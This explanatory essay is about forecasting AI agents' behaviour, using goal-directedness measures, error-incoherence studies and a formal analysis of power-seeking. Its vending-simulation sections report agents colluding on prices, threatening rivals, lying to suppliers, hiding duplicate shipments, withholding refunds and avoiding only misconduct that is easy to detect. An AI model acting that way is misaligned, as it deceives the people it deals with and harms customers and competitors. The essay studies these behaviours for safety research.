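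A researcher could apply the same method to a simulated company. In separate tests, the researcher could give an agent advertising records and ask which channel is best, ask it to forecast renewals, and have it bargain with a customer. The researcher could then simulate a company run at those levels of skill. If that company made $10 million and the agent made only $2 million when running the company itself, the agent would be failing to use abilities it has. But an agent running a company also has to notice that the advertising records are worth checking, and the first test doesn't measure this because the researcher supplies the records.

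## Predicting what agents will do

An owner who hands a company to an agent mostly wants to know what it will do next, and may never test its separate skills. Suppose a purchasing agent learns of a cheaper supplier. An observer could in principle predict its response by calculating every operation in its network, which Dennett called the physical stance. Under the design stance, the observer predicts the response from what the developers built the agent to do. Under the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the agent wants to save money, believes the prices it has read and acts sensibly on that desire and belief, and so predicts that it will switch.

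Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps them predict its behavior, even if nothing in the system looks like a goal. Two descriptions can also be equally good, as when "it wants to save money" and "it wants to please its owner" predict the same behavior. On this view rationality is a matter of degree, because assuming rationality predicts some systems better than others.

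### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and then moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

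1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every success rate the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. With a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and rises as the mouse becomes more reliable.
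3. Pick the β that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is about 0.69, which gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss.

For the mouse, this gives

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. The score measures evidence for the cheese-seeking model over random movement. If the mouse goes toward the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that record is about 6.9 times as likely under the cheese-seeking model as under coin tosses.

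A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, since anyone who knows whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese can predict its behavior perfectly. A low score is harder to interpret, because a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may be bad at finding it or may not want it much. Everitt and colleagues' later measure separates ability from motivation by testing ability first.

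If the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of candidate utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The result depends on which functions are in the set. If one of them rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did, any agent that never randomises gets the maximum score, just as any policy maximises some utility function over whole histories.

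### What the number depends on

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score. They support this with variations on the mouse example.

In one case, there is no cheese, so every way of wandering about is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese gets the same score as one that doesn't. In another, two mice can see each other move. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its own best move depends on the answer. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, and methods that model several agents reasoning about one another quickly require too much computation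 to be practical.

The mouse's goal is also open to interpretation. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. All four goals predict the same moves in the original grid.

Looking inside the system may not settle the question. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals in any one recognisable way. But differently arranged weights can compute the same function, so goals are hard to identify from raw weights. The researchers who found plans in the Sokoban agent examined its internal activity instead.

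The lack of objectivity matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, since Dennett's test was predictive success. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful tools if people state their assumptions. Uncertainty about the agent's goal is a more serious problem in practice. The goals "make money" and "make money honestly" fit an agent's record equally well until the agent could profit by lying.

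### When money predicts misconduct

Andon Labs tells agents in its vending simulations to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balances after a year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. An observer who assumed that the agents cared only about money would expect them to fix prices, bluff suppliers and avoid paying refunds whenever this was profitable, and many of them did.

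Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion. It decided that the rules allowed price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Three earlier Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) had gone further by lying about refunds and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found no such deception or coercion in Opus 4.8.

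The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it started every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These samples are small enough that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

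Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models didn't collude at all, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the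 time or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made up the number.

The payoffs therefore predicted the kinds of misconduct fairly well, but they were much worse at predicting which agents would engage in it. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5, with the same goal, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still had the highest average balance of any model. Collusion did not guarantee success either, since Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena.

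### Instructions, training or calculation

The instructions may explain much of this behaviour. An agent told to do whatever it takes could understand this as permission to bluff, as an honest person might at poker. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they weren't real. Such an agent might treat real customers better.

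But the instructions alone can't explain why models with the same goal behaved so differently. Andon Labs suggests that models want to misbehave if their training rewarded it, and that they then justify it to themselves. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it under the name "market stabilization". Training probably accounts for much of the difference between models, but comparing finished models can't isolate its effect, because training may have changed how a model interprets the instructions, how willing it is to lie, or both.

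Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. An agent that cared only about its balance would refuse only if it expected the fraud to leave it worse off. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful it is. Opus 4.8 likewise seemed to decline unethical actions out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity.

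Running the simulation many times with different risks of a fine would help to distinguish these motives. Suppose a cartel is worth $400 to an agent, but an inspector will notice it with probability p and impose a $2,000 fine. An agent that maximises its expected balance should join if p is below 0.2 and refuse if it is above. One that objects to cartels on principle would refuse even if p were zero, and one that imitates ruthless executives from its training data might join at 0.5.

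A profit-maximising agent that looks ahead should keep useful truces for most of the year and break them near the end, when rivals have little time left to retaliate. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, but we would need to know when it broke them to tell whether it followed this pattern.

### Errors that don't repeat

Hägele and colleagues doubt that the failures of capable agents will look like the pursuit of a goal at all. They base this on how much of a model's error stays the same across repeated attempts, which they measure by dividing the error into two parts:

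error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three agents each answer the same multiple-choice question ten times, and the correct answer is A. The table uses squared error. For each answer, the chosen option counts as 1 and the other three as 0, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer.

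| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The last two agents are equally accurate, but the second of the two makes more predictable errors. The researchers used a logarithmic version for their main results on multiple-choice questions, and squared error gave similar results.

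On programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests an agent's code passed. If an agent passes a test with probability q, its error on that test is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q), so the share of error due to variance, its incoherence, is q. Incoherence is therefore 90% for an agent that passes nine times in ten and 10% for one that passes once in ten. This measure will always count a reliable agent's rare failures as incoherent.

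The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually running each question at least 30 times. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, but this could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

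Thinking longer doesn't necessarily make an agent erratic. An attempt may run long because something went wrong early. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors on easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy.

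Another experiment separated the choice of goal from skill at pursuing it. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over a long sequence. But like models trained only on text, these networks had no practice recovering from their own mistakes, because they learned only from the program's correct steps.

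### Scattered errors and steady goals

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. The results are good evidence that the tested models' mistakes varied, especially in long attempts. They are weaker evidence about whether the models had consistent goals, since even a chess player who always wants to win blunders in different ways.

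An agent can also pursue one goal by many routes. Opus 5.5 invented a price history for one supplier and misquoted its current prices to another, and both lies were meant to get a lower price. Someone who compared only the wording of its emails would find a lot of variance. One of the paper's measures has this weakness. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the answers varied in a numerical representation of the text, with no correct answer for comparison.

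An agent can be consistently wrong without having a goal. If it has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will give that date every time.

Incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the agent gets more reliable. Suppose a better model reduces bias² from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its total error falls from 0.30 to 0.07, but the share from variance rises from 33% to 71%. Its behaviour is still easier to predict, because it varies half as much and usually does what it should.

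The tasks also matter, because Hägele and colleagues chose questions and programming problems with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They warn that a mismatch between the two could become the main source of error as models get better at pursuing whatever they were trained on. An instruction to maximise a bank balance creates a similar mismatch, since the owner presumably also wants the agent to obey the law. The lies to suppliers could therefore become more regular as agents improve, even if the agents' arithmetic mistakes remain random.

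Agents newer than these 2025 models complete much longer tasks. They couldn't do so if their errors kept building up, so they must either make fewer errors or correct more of them. Averaging repeated answers is also an easy way to remove part of the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the third agent in the table, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09, and its share of the error from 60% to 16%.

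The researchers point out that averaging several attempts is usually impractical for actions in the real world, because an agent can't undo them and start again. But an agent could draft eight emails to a supplier, compare them and send one. A harness that did this would make the agent's behaviour more consistent, including any bad behaviour that most of the drafts shared.

### Will agents seek power by default?

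The most consequential forecast based on expected utility is that advanced agents will try to gain power whatever their goals, because power is useful for almost anything. Researchers call such a broadly useful aim a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney works out how much of this forecast follows from assuming that an agent maximises expected utility.

In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give those outcomes a wider range of probabilities. The observer knows nothing about the agent's goals, so a random process assigns the agent's utilities without favouring any outcome. The agent then chooses between situations that each lead to further choices.

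Suppose one door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a choice between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the second door. An agent that prefers A can get it either way, so it picks a door at random. If each preference is equally likely and there are no ties, the agent has a 75% chance of taking the second door. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything the other does and more. If the extra options improve its prospects in every direction, as additional money or computing power might, it is practically certain to choose the situation that includes them.

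Survival fits this pattern because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, which is all that an agent that doesn't survive can do. Free information also fits because the agent can always ignore it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

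| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The figures are expected utilities, where an outcome has utility 1 if the agent is content with it and 0 otherwise. The two agents choose different paths, so ranking the paths by power cannot predict both choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict the more likely choice in every case without more information about the agent's goals.

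The forecast is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find that attractive, unless the downsides of seeking it were too great or the alternative was already very good. The theory predicts much less if many powerful agents and people keep one another in check.

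The theory also assumes that the agent will maximise expected utility in its later choices and is certain that it will. The result in the example with the doors depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the agent expects to pick the outcome it prefers only 80% of the time once it is through the second door. If it prefers A, it should now take the first door, where it can't make a mistake. The chance of choosing the second door falls from 75% to 50%, so the extra option no longer makes that door the more likely choice. An agent that doesn't look ahead might not notice the later choice.

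An agent without fully coherent preferences can still seek power, since the coherence argument is only one reason to expect power-seeking. In a vending simulation, Fable 5 was instructed to make money and planned to control a rival's supplies, which would have brought in money. Predicting such a plan requires a known goal and some foresight, but not a random utility function or a proof. But this small scheme is weak evidence that the same agent would take large risks for near-absolute power. It might also object to seizing power, as it objected to insurance fraud. Tarsney notes that if agents can have such aversions, no instrumental goal is certain to attract them, although if we don't know an agent's values, we have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

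As with the 200-step database task, even a 2% chance of error at each step would make most long plans fail if the errors weren't corrected. Scattered errors might therefore ruin a long attempt to gain power, even if the agent consistently wanted it. They offer much less protection if the agent can notice its mistakes and try again.

### Choosing how to predict

Some forecasts need an agent to be almost fully coherent, such as the exact risk of a fine at which it will leave a cartel, or how much it would give up for a small chance of near-absolute power. Calculating these figures assumes that the agent has stable utilities, acts on its probabilities, and looks far enough ahead to connect the two. Preferences inferred from a questionnaire are a poor basis for this, because they can change with wording and context. It is safer to vary the fine in a realistic trial and observe when the agent's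 behaviour changes.

If agents tend even roughly towards a goal, a designer can predict the direction in which their behaviour will shift when incentives change. If a false quote gets an agent a lower price and nobody checks, some agents will probably use false quotes, and more will do so as the savings grow. This forecast holds even if agents make many random errors, and it is often all a designer needs. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of hiding a duplicate shipment in a given month, ten will do it on average, and the designer can have deliveries checked against invoices without knowing which agents are responsible.

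For a routine task, an agent's own record is usually the best guide to what it will do, provided that the model, harness, instructions and setting stay the same. Opus 5 colluded in six Arena games out of six, which is enough to predict collusion in a seventh without calculating the agent's utilities. But six games is a small sample, compatible with a true collusion rate as low as about 60%.

A record of one model's behavior is less useful for predicting what another model will do. Predictions about Opus 5.5 based on Opus 5 would have been right about the lies to suppliers and the missing refunds but wrong about the cartels. Predictions about GPT-6 Sol based on GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about the lies.

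An agent's record can also mislead when the stakes change, as when the agent moves from simulated customers to real ones, and there may be no record for a rare opportunity such as near-absolute power. The forecaster then has to ask what the agent would gain, which is a less reliable method. The two methods work best together when a trial is possible. Suppose an agent has used false quotes in half of its negotiations, and its owner starts to check them. The agent should lie less often if it responds to penalties, but continue at the old rate if it lies out of habit. A few dozen trial negotiations with the checks in place would show which forecast to use.
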